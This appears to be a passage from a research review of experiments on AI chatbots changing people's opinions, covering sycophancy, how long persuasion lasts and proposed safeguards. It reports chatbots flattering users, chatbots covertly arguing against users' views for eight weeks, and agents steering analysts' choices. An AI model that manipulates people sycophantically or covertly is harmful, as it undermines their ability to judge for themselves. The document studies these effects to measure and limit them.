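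Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's views barely shifted, but their experiment can't show that the chatbot had no influence. The control group also read an opposing argument, so the comparison measures only what conversation adds. In the much larger British experiments, conversation added about 3 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to about 0.12 on a five-point scale. Jiang and colleagues' estimate for the standard chatbot is also 0.12, but with about 80 people per group they could not distinguish this from zero. The match may be a coincidence, because their measure treats a person whose view hardened the same as one whom the chatbot persuaded.

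The model's drift toward the user's view, which is related to sycophancy, makes a small change in the user's opinion hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot told to oppose a TikTok ban concedes most of the mother's points by the fourth turn, and she still supports the ban. It would be unclear whether she had resisted a strong case or never heard one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also notes that researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, from agreement with factual errors to support for the user's side in a personal conflict. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge. By this standard, at least 87 percent of conversations in each group were sycophantic. People felt they agreed more with the model in those conversations and rated it more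 persuasive, but there was no detectable difference in how much their opinions changed.

That null result is weak because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.4 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as that of the model with no assigned position. The average could also hide an effect, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone should move supporters and opponents of feminism in opposite directions. The team tested for this pattern but found no clear result.

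In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and then for each decision a computer assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study had predicted the reverse.

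This is probably because even a sycophantic chatbot can mention something its user had overlooked. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not push them farther apart than having no chatbot did. The decisions were mostly economic, and people had only just formed a leaning on them. Someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years has probably already heard the considerations a chatbot would raise.

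A chatbot that disagrees with people may change more minds than one that agrees. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33 percent after one that always agreed and 31 percent after a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant.

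### Good arguments, cheaply supplied

The contest with the debaters suggests that an AI persuades in much the same way as a well-informed person, but faster. Among the human persuaders, too, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and the AI's lead over the best of them disappeared when it had to write at their pace.

Formal debates had similar results. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) pitted Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters judged each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2 percent of the judgments and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans, but about as convincing, with evidence of similar quality.

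Raters' own views tended to shift toward whichever side they thought had won, whether that was the AI or the human. This fits the idea that people respond to the arguments and not to their source, but it doesn't establish that the winning arguments caused the shift. Raters who come to favor one side for some other reason may also be more likely to call it the winner. Comparing raters who read the debate with others who read only one side's speeches would show the effect of each debater's arguments more directly.

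If speed is AI's main advantage, it may shrink when people can talk. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. In the spoken conversations about feminism, the person and the model together spoke about 126 words a minute, and the model had to speak at a pace people could follow. A debater could therefore make far more claims by telephone than by keyboard, while an AI could make fewer than it does in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. They also matched strangers, and people may give more weight to a friend's opinion than to many statistics.

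Even if humans could have the same influence, AI makes it available to more people. A campaign could not find enough champion debaters to talk with every undecided voter, but it could run thousands of AI conversations at once, on subjects that nobody had spent eight hours researching. Crediting the persuasion to "good arguments" is also generous, because it seems to depend more on the number of claims than on whether they are true.

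### Whether longer conversations persuade more

The amount of information people received predicted persuasion far better than the number of times they replied. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed-down AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted one, but the effects of the two differed by 4.2 points. The coached debaters had the same effect as the slowed-down AI in only 4.7 turns.

The number of turns depends partly on how the chatbot writes. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), conversations with a chatbot that adapted to people's bodily signals were 0.77 turns shorter than conversations with the same chatbot without the signals, yet people rated the adaptive chatbot as more persuasive. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question, compared with 92 percent without the signals. A chatbot that ends every message with a question will probably get more replies, whatever people think of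 its argument.

Liking a chatbot doesn't necessarily prolong the conversation either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66, but had about the same number of exchanges with each (3.28 and 3.57). Long messages aren't a clear sign of engagement. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) reports that chat users who wrote more words per turn tended to say they were less engaged, although none of the study's correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

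People who keep talking also differ from people who stop. Suppose half the participants are curious about a TikTok ban. They move 12 points in the first two turns, then chat for six more turns without moving farther. The others move 4 points and leave after two turns. People with long conversations have moved three times as far as people with short ones, even though the extra turns had no effect. The bias can also run the other way, because people who strongly disagree may stay to argue and people the chatbot has convinced have no reason to continue.

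Conversation length also varies with what is said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show whether such messages kept people talking or came up mainly with people who would have stayed anyway.

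Following the same people from turn to turn avoids part of the problem. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured how far people accepted a persuader's case after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose early on but did not change significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that people's messages showed fewer changes of position as a conversation went on. But some of their conversations lasted more than 20 turns and others only a few, so the later turns come from an increasingly unusual group of people.

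Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to measure its effect. They could end conversations after two, five or ten turns and include everyone in the analysis, even those who left before their limit. If most of the change happens in the first few turns, as these results suggest, an hour-long conversation with a chatbot may persuade people little more than a five-minute one.

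## How long the influence lasts

Almost every effect described so far comes from answers that people gave within minutes of reading or chatting. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, nearly all experiments in the field measure opinions this way, and few researchers contact participants again. Suppose that in April a chatbot persuades the school-board mother to support a TikTok ban, but the board doesn't ask parents until June. The chatbot's influence on her answer depends on how much of the change remains.

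Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that is still there at a later measurement:

persistence = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

If a conversation moves people 10 points and 4 remain a month later, persistence is 40 percent.

### What a follow-up has to get right

Both effects in the formula are differences from a control group, so the control group has to answer the follow-up too. Suppose a scandal about TikTok raises everyone's support for a ban by 3 points during that month. People who talked to the chatbot would then be 7 points above where they started, which looks like 70 percent persistence, although only 4 of those points come from the chatbot. Experiments that recruit only people with an extreme view have the opposite problem. Some recruits gave a higher rating than usual on the first day and will give a lower one next time, whatever they read in between. A control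 group recruited the same way shows how large that drop is.

Attrition, the loss of participants between measurements, can also distort the result. A chatbot might move all participants by 10 points on average, but move those who later return by only 6. If 4 points remain among those who return, they have kept two-thirds of their change, but dividing 4 by 10 would give only 40%. Researchers should therefore calculate the immediate and lasting effects from the same people. Attrition distorts the result more when it differs between groups. If people who resented the chatbot's arguments skip the follow-up, those who remain will favor its position more than the control group does, even if the chatbot had no lasting effect on anyone.

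Asking participants the same question twice can also make the influence seem to last longer than it does. A mother who rated her support at 70 right after the conversation may remember that number and repeat it to be consistent, even though her support has drifted back to 62. The control group has no such number to remember, so comparing against it doesn't correct for this. Researchers could check for the problem by skipping the immediate rating for a random half of the participants.

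The immediate effect may be overstated, because some people change their rating to please the researcher. If ratings shift by 10 points at first and 4 points remain a month later, 40 percent of the effect appears to have lasted. But if 3 of the 10 points were politeness, people kept 4 of the 7 points of real change, or 57 percent. Low persistence can therefore mean that people returned to their old views or that some of them never changed their minds.

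### Political views after one month and after ten

In their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 10 points. When the researchers contacted participants again one month later, between 36 and 42 percent of that effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

The longest follow-up is from Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, they invited everyone back, and 2,782 people, about 69 percent of those who had discussed a policy, rated that policy again. Most had held their conversation about ten months earlier, and some about five. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

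The AI kept about 14 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent, but the intervals allow up to 26 percent for either. The AI still had a significant lead of 1.5 points, but it began with a larger effect, so this lead doesn't show that its changes were more durable. The results also show no sign that they were less durable, which Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect. The AI's long, fast messages may have left people little time to think of objections, and opinions that change without much thought tend to change back.

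Attrition is unlikely to explain the AI's lead. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned for the follow-up at similar rates, and the lead remained when the team gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who dropped out. However, the team did not preregister the follow-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that careless answers or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that is still present after months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but the argument doesn't show how many of the 11 points that disappeared were real changes of mind.

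Together, the two follow-ups suggest that the change in opinion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. If people lost 60 percent of the remaining effect every month, a 12.9-point change would shrink to about 0.13 points after five months and to almost nothing after ten. The AI's effect was well above that, even at the bottom of its confidence interval. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. Still, a small part of the change may last a very long time.

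About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. People received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence the first time to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it remained. Some people who gave the first time may have felt that they had done their share.

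Fading influence matters less when people act soon after they are persuaded. If a mother signs a petition on the evening of the conversation, her signature still counts even if she has returned to her old view by the summer. A campaign could take advantage of this by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote.

### Conspiracy beliefs and other changes that faded less

The best-known evidence of a lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there when the team contacted them again after about ten days and after two months.

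*Science*, which published the experiment, attached a warning to it in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the team had applied its rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The team reports that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, significance and approximate size, and *Science* is evaluating these results. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the Dartmouth political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is good evidence for the initial drop, but it is less clear that it supports the two-month result, because Nyhan's team would need to have followed participants for just as long.

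Some smaller or shorter experiments detected no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation with an AI made 400 people more willing to admit that they could be wrong. The measured effect was the same size two weeks later, but the confidence interval for the difference still allows a loss of about half.

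*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that was still present after two weeks. About 50 people talked to both a chatbot that argued about moral questions and a neutral one. On an index of movement toward the first chatbot's position, the gap between the two conditions was 0.11 right afterward and 0.13 two weeks later. The increase is probably noise, because answers varied much more at the follow-up and the gap was only just significant (p = .043).

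| Experiment | Delay | Sample | Immediate effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | Part of 76,977 | About 10 points | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 5–10 months | 2,782 in all groups | 12.9 points | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 2,782 in all groups | 7.3 points | 5%, not significant |
| The same, donations after AI | 4.5 months | 2,888 at the start | 21 pence | Not detectable |
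| Costello and colleagues | 2 months | 2,190 at the start | 20% drop in belief | Effect still present |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | 2 weeks | 400 | About 0.4 standard deviations | About 100% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | 2 weeks | About 50 | 0.11 on an index | About 120% |

### Why some changes may last longer than others

One possible reason for the difference between conspiracy theories and policies is that a factual correction leaves less to remember. Someone may believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. If he learns that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, he can forget the temperatures and still remember that the argument is wrong. The case for a policy usually depends on weighing many considerations. As the mother forgets what the chatbot told her about attention spans and screen time,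 she may return to her earlier view.

Facts matter to the initial change. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conspiracy belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI could offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, and by only 3.8 points when it couldn't use facts. This doesn't show that facts make the change last. In the study with the ten-month follow-up, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and most of its effect still disappeared. If facts help a change last, it may be because they remove a specific reason for a belief, rather than because of their number.

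People's views on unfamiliar policies are probably easy to change because they have few reasons of their own to weigh against the AI's. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. Afterward, little in daily life reminds people of the arguments, so they may fall back on a general leaning, such as what their party would probably say. But they also rarely encounter anything that contradicts the arguments, which could help the change last.

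The drop in conspiracy belief was still there after two months. This is surprising because changes in strong beliefs should wear off sooner than changes in weak ones, as the believer's friends and favorite websites will keep repeating the belief after the conversation ends. Perhaps people who begin to doubt a theory also stop looking for material about it.

Strong views may also weaken without changing direction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never detectably increased their confidence. A follow-up that measures only which side people are on would miss this drop in confidence.

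These explanations are hard to test by comparing the rows of the table, because the experiments differ in models, participants and questions as well as topics. A direct test would give the same people the same chatbot on a randomly chosen topic and wait equally long each time before measuring their views again. New conspiracy theories would help test whether it matters how long people have held a belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when nobody could have believed a theory about it for long. If corrections of new and old theories last equally well, the age of a belief probably matters little.

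### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that argued only when a topic came up naturally. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever that policy came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

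Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations but 21 times as large in percentage points. Rounding may explain some of this discrepancy, since anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points rounds to 1, so the ratio of 11 is safer to quote.

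The covert effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. Even the upper end of the range, about 0.12, is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

Forgetting may be one reason the covert arguments had so little effect, but it can't account for most of the gap between their effect and that of the open conversation. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect was presumably fresh when people gave their views, while a covert argument could have been almost two months old. But if everyone had one covert exchange as persuasive as the open conversation and lost 60 percent of its effect by the end, they would still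 have moved by 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the observed shift.

Low exposure is a more promising explanation. On the same assumptions, the observed shift would occur if only about one person in four had such an exchange. That is plausible, because people ask chatbots for recipes and help with emails, and many could go two months without bringing up a particular economic policy. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving an argument and accepting it. In a survey experiment, almost everyone receives the argument, so the experiment measures only whether they accept it.

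The same shift would result if half the participants had an exchange half as persuasive. The chatbot moved people on this policy in the open conversation, so there was a good case to make. But a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't deliver 37 factual claims to somebody who asked a passing question about prices. In *Just the Facts*, cutting the AI's words by half and its claims by a third did not detectably weaken its effect, so a moderately shorter case might do nearly as well, but a covert remark of two sentences is much shorter than that.

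Resistance seems less likely to be the main cause. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, and Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot gave no such warning. People may even resist machines less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about topics such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and were persuaded more. In the experiment on health conspiracies, by contrast, the AI persuaded people more when they took it for a human. Perhaps people have less reason to distrust a machine about exercise than about a disease.

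Chat logs could distinguish low exposure from weak arguments. Some people in both the covert group and the ordinary group will have raised the policy, and the covert instructions could hardly have affected whether they first did so. Comparing only these people would show how much covert persuasion changes the views of those who encounter it. If that effect were 0.15 standard deviations, a chatbot could have far more influence on subjects that people discuss with it every week, such as health or relationships.

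Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasion seen in experiments hasn't appeared in real life. The eight-week experiment strongly supports this view for chatbots that wait for users to mention politics, but gives it less support for campaigns that start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Without a control group, a real shift of 1 or 2 points would also be very hard to see in an election result.

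### Many small exposures

Studies of gaze and search give almost no information about how long the influence lasts. In the persona-debate experiment, participants gave their stance as soon as they finished each topic. In the health-summary experiment, participants rated their attitudes only once, just after reading the mock results page. The last ratings in the experiments with podcasts and with chatbots for search also came in the same session. Measuring views only within the session is common in persuasion research. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) lists the lack of a follow-up, for instance after ten days or two months, among its limitations.

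A follow-up to the health-summary experiment would need far more people than the original. The one-sided summaries had an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. If 40 percent of that remained after a month, as with the political conversations, the effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per group. If only 14 percent remained after ten months, detecting it would take about 13,000 people per group.

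Search summaries might still have a large effect if people keep seeing them. Suppose an overview moves a reader by 2 points each week and 80 percent of any change survives from one week to the next, which leaves about 40 percent after a month. If every exposure has its full effect, the total approaches a ceiling:

total effect = effect of one exposure / (1 − share surviving each week) = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points

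She would reach about 8 of those 10 points after eight weeks. On these assumptions, small weekly nudges would shift her view almost as much as a full conversation with GPT-4o, and the shift would last as long as the nudges continued. If a small part of each change never fades, as the ten-month follow-up tentatively suggests, her view could keep moving past 10 points.

The effects of repeated exposures probably don't add up in full. A reader learns little from the eighth summary warning of E. coli in raw milk that she didn't learn from the first. She may also see summaries that favor the other side, or stop searching for the subject once she has made up her mind. The eight-week chatbot experiment is some evidence against a large cumulative effect, but only to the extent that people saw the covert arguments more than once.

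Researchers have begun to collect data on repeated conversations. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the model but not the number of conversations. The data can therefore show how opinions develop, but not how much the fourth conversation changed them beyond the first three.

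To measure the effect of repeated exposure, researchers would have to vary the number of exposures at random. Some people could see a one-sided overview once and others in each of four or eight weeks, with balanced overviews in the remaining weeks. Everyone would rate the subject a month after the last overview. Among those who saw several one-sided overviews, half could get the same argument every time and half a new one. If only new arguments increased the influence, a company that shows the same slanted paragraph for a year would have little more influence than one that shows it once.

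## Ways to limit the influence, and the evidence for each

A company could show millions of people the same one-sided paragraph for a year without making a false claim. People disagree about whether that would be wrong, and so about what a safeguard should prevent. Some would limit any shift in opinion that an AI causes. Others object only to shifts that are covert, that are caused by false claims, or that people would reject if they thought them over.

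### Which shifts are a problem

The argument for limiting every shift in opinion is that a few AI models advise a large part of the population and may all lean the same way, whereas newspaper columnists lean in different directions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a worry on both the political right and left that biased models will shift support toward the other side in an undemocratic way. That could happen even if every answer were accurate. But limiting every shift would also rule out useful answers. A mother who asks a chatbot how a TikTok ban would work hopes to learn something, and what she learns may change her opinion.

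People who object only to covert influence want users to have a chance to defend themselves. Users who know that a chatbot is arguing for one side can discount its claims, look up the other side or close the window. A writing assistant with a hidden bias takes away that chance. But openness seems to protect people's choices better than their opinions. Labels and warnings have mostly done little to reduce shifts in opinion, and one openly persuasive conversation changed people's opinions much more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did.

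A standard based on false claims is practical because fact-checkers can apply it. Hewitt and colleagues' reason for it is that a democracy may need informed citizens to make good decisions, and influence unrelated to the truth could crowd out influence that depends on it. The standard also permits accurate AI arguments, which may improve people's judgment. A rule against AI influence would block that benefit, for example when an AI uses good evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. But people often can't tell good evidence from bad, as the contest between AI and human persuaders suggested. A one-sided summary can also pass a fact-check and still mislead people by leaving things out.

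The remaining standard is what people would think on reflection. Anthropic's research on how chatbots can disempower their users describes the harm as a reduced ability to form accurate beliefs, make "authentic value judgments" and act on one's own values. On this view, the mother's new opinion is fine if she would keep it after hearing the other side and learning how the chatbot had presented the issue. Failing this standard is close to what people ordinarily mean by being manipulated, but it is hard to measure. The experiment on biased writing assistants came close to measuring it by telling some participants about the bias afterward. Their views didn't move back, but it isn't clear whether they had thought it over and still agreed.

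### Comparing chatbots with citizens who deliberate

Hewitt and colleagues try to avoid this disagreement by judging the process that changes people's views instead of the direction of the change. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organizers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question competing experts. Then they poll the same people again. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it counts in a chatbot's favor if talking to it moves people in the same direction.

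The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics were political, such as taxes and ways of voting, and six were about chatbots, such as whether companies should make them humanlike. The team randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to a topic and to one of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4). Nobody instructed the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, while the control group talked to the model about travel.

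About 44 percent of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. On an 11-point scale, individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages include movement in either direction, as well as the random changes that occur whenever people answer a question twice, so they are not comparable with the persuasive effects in other experiments.

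The main result is that proposals whose average support had risen in the deliberative polls tended to gain support on average after the chatbot conversations too (p = .02 for the political questions and .01 for the chatbot questions). The travel group showed no such pattern, so the effect seems to come from discussing the topic, not from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

This is weaker agreement than it may sound. Suppose deliberation raises support for one proposal by 1 point and lowers support for another by 0.5, while chatbots raise the first by 0.4 and lower the second by 0.2. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, even though the chatbots moved people only 40% as far. The correlation also doesn't show whether the chatbots used good arguments.

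Unlike the chatbot conversations, deliberation also brought people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the original political polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, although that rise was not significantly larger than the control group's (p = .07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, which strangers with different politics are less likely to do. They have not tested this explanation.

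The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed opinions, though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of conversation quality. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to identify an unusually influential model. But the experiment had only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so it could have missed sizable differences between models.

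A critic can reject the standard itself. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere." If the briefing writers and the models relied on much the same reports, their agreement might only show a shared slant. That agreement would not reassure a conservative who distrusts academic experts. The standard also comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls go out of date too, and the team left out immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

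A chatbot could also inform people better than a deliberative poll, by giving them a fact the poll's participants never heard, and get a worse score as a result. Hewitt and colleagues therefore don't want companies to train models to match the polls. They suggest investigating large differences individually, especially those that would profit the model's maker. The chatbot questions are useful here because AI companies have an interest in the answers. Used this way, the benchmark could detect a model that pushes the public toward positions that informed discussion doesn't favor. It wouldn't detect a model that deceives people into a sensible position, or one that misleads supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel out.

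### Letting two AIs argue

In the persona experiment, a debate changed views on questions such as whether to ban TikTok no more than a two-column list of arguments did. Those questions have no agreed answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the debate improved anyone's judgment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions that do have an answer. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones."

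Participants first decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate version, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question either copy. In the other version, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which the researchers picked at random. Participants then judged the claim again.

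Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With the single adviser, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, 10 percentage points below debate. In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for skeptics, though the 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant. Debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points. The gap is wider for the mainstream group because its share of correct judgments fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent with the single adviser, while the skeptics improved somewhat with either method.

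A random adviser is a weak rival because it is wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for advisers who argued for the correct answer and advisers who argued for the wrong one. Pooling those figures across participants gives the following percentages of correct judgments:

| Help received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63 | 70 |
| Single adviser arguing for the correct answer | 62 | 84 |
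| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61 | 37 |

An adviser who is right improves people's accuracy much more than a debate does. If people reacted the same way whatever the adviser's record, a single adviser would beat debate once it was right more than about 70 percent of the time. The actual threshold may be lower, because people who learn that an adviser is reliable will probably follow it more. Adding a second chatbot to argue for the wrong answer could therefore make people less accurate on questions that a chatbot usually gets right. Debate makes most sense when nobody knows how far to trust the model, or when its maker may have biased it.

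Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after the single adviser, where lower is better. Always stating 50 percent confidence would give a score of 0.25, which is better than people did after talking to one adviser. People who had watched a debate scored only slightly better than 0.25, and they were still overconfident.

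All the sessions, 448 of each kind, came from the same 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. At least some of the reported tests treat every session as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Debate was not clearly better at correcting people who were sure of a wrong answer. It corrected 33 percent of their mistakes, while the single adviser corrected 42 percent, a difference that could be chance.

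Debate between models would expose a false claim when the opposing model has the evidence to answer it. It would miss errors that both models share, and it can't settle how much a school should value concentration over freedom. It also requires more reading, and people who look at an AI overview and little else on a search page seem unlikely to read three rounds of argument.

### Asking the user first

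Herdağdelen and colleagues, whose trial found that analysts mostly followed their agent's randomly assigned lean, propose two changes to how agents give advice. As KIberblick reports, an agent could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's assessment before offering its own. The researchers also want agents to make decision points visible during the work. The trial tested none of these proposals, but some of its results suggest how much they might help.

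The agent's lean changed analytical choices by 72 percentage points overall, and by 53 when participants had already taken a side. Having the agent ask for people's views first might therefore reduce its influence but leave most of it in place. The reduction may be smaller than these figures suggest, because participants who took a side early probably had firmer views than those who didn't. An analyst who has never considered whether to measure yield by land or by cost can only guess when the agent asks, and may give up that guess easily.

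The COVID-19 experiment had a similar result. All participants recorded an answer before getting any advice, but when the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of their final answers were right. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first answer, so committing to one may have helped somewhat. A written first answer at least lets people notice that they have changed their minds. That would address one of the more troubling results of Anthropic's trial, in which many analysts regarded a recommendation as their own after the agent had shaped the analysis behind it.

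Presenting the best case for each option is closer to a debate, except that one agent writes both sides. An agent that favors one option could write three strong paragraphs for yield per hectare and one weak paragraph for yield per cost. Researchers could test for this by keeping the coin flips from Anthropic's trial and telling half the agents to argue for both options. If the share of those agents' participants who chose the agent's preferred option fell from 86 percent toward 50 percent, the second argument would be reducing the agent's influence.

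One possible way to limit an agent's influence is to show users the choices it made without asking them. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an article written by an AI, describes two studies that tested this, one from the University of Washington and the other from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. In both, users deferred less to the agent and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. Neither study involved real stakes or compared this approach with having the agent ask questions first.

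Users and companies may resist the extra effort. In interviews for the DeepMind study, 11 of 12 people who used agents admitted that they turned to other work during a run, and seven of those 11 turned to their phones or social media. A company that tests its product for speed and ease of use would probably remove a feature that makes people stop and think. Turner suggests that users add a standing instruction for their agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, but this helps only people who already know they have a problem.

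Explaining an AI's answer seems to limit its influence less. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and showing them which areas of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Highlighting those areas doesn't show a doctor what else the patient might have.

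Training may not be enough either. In a trial in Lahore that Bihorac also describes, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who later had access to AI suggestions that included some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who had only accurate ones. Every physician took the course, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have been larger without it. Paying people for correct answers helped a little in the film experiments, but few chatbot users are paid for correct answers.

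### What companies ask of their models

AI companies could limit the influence by changing how their models behave. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organizes the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

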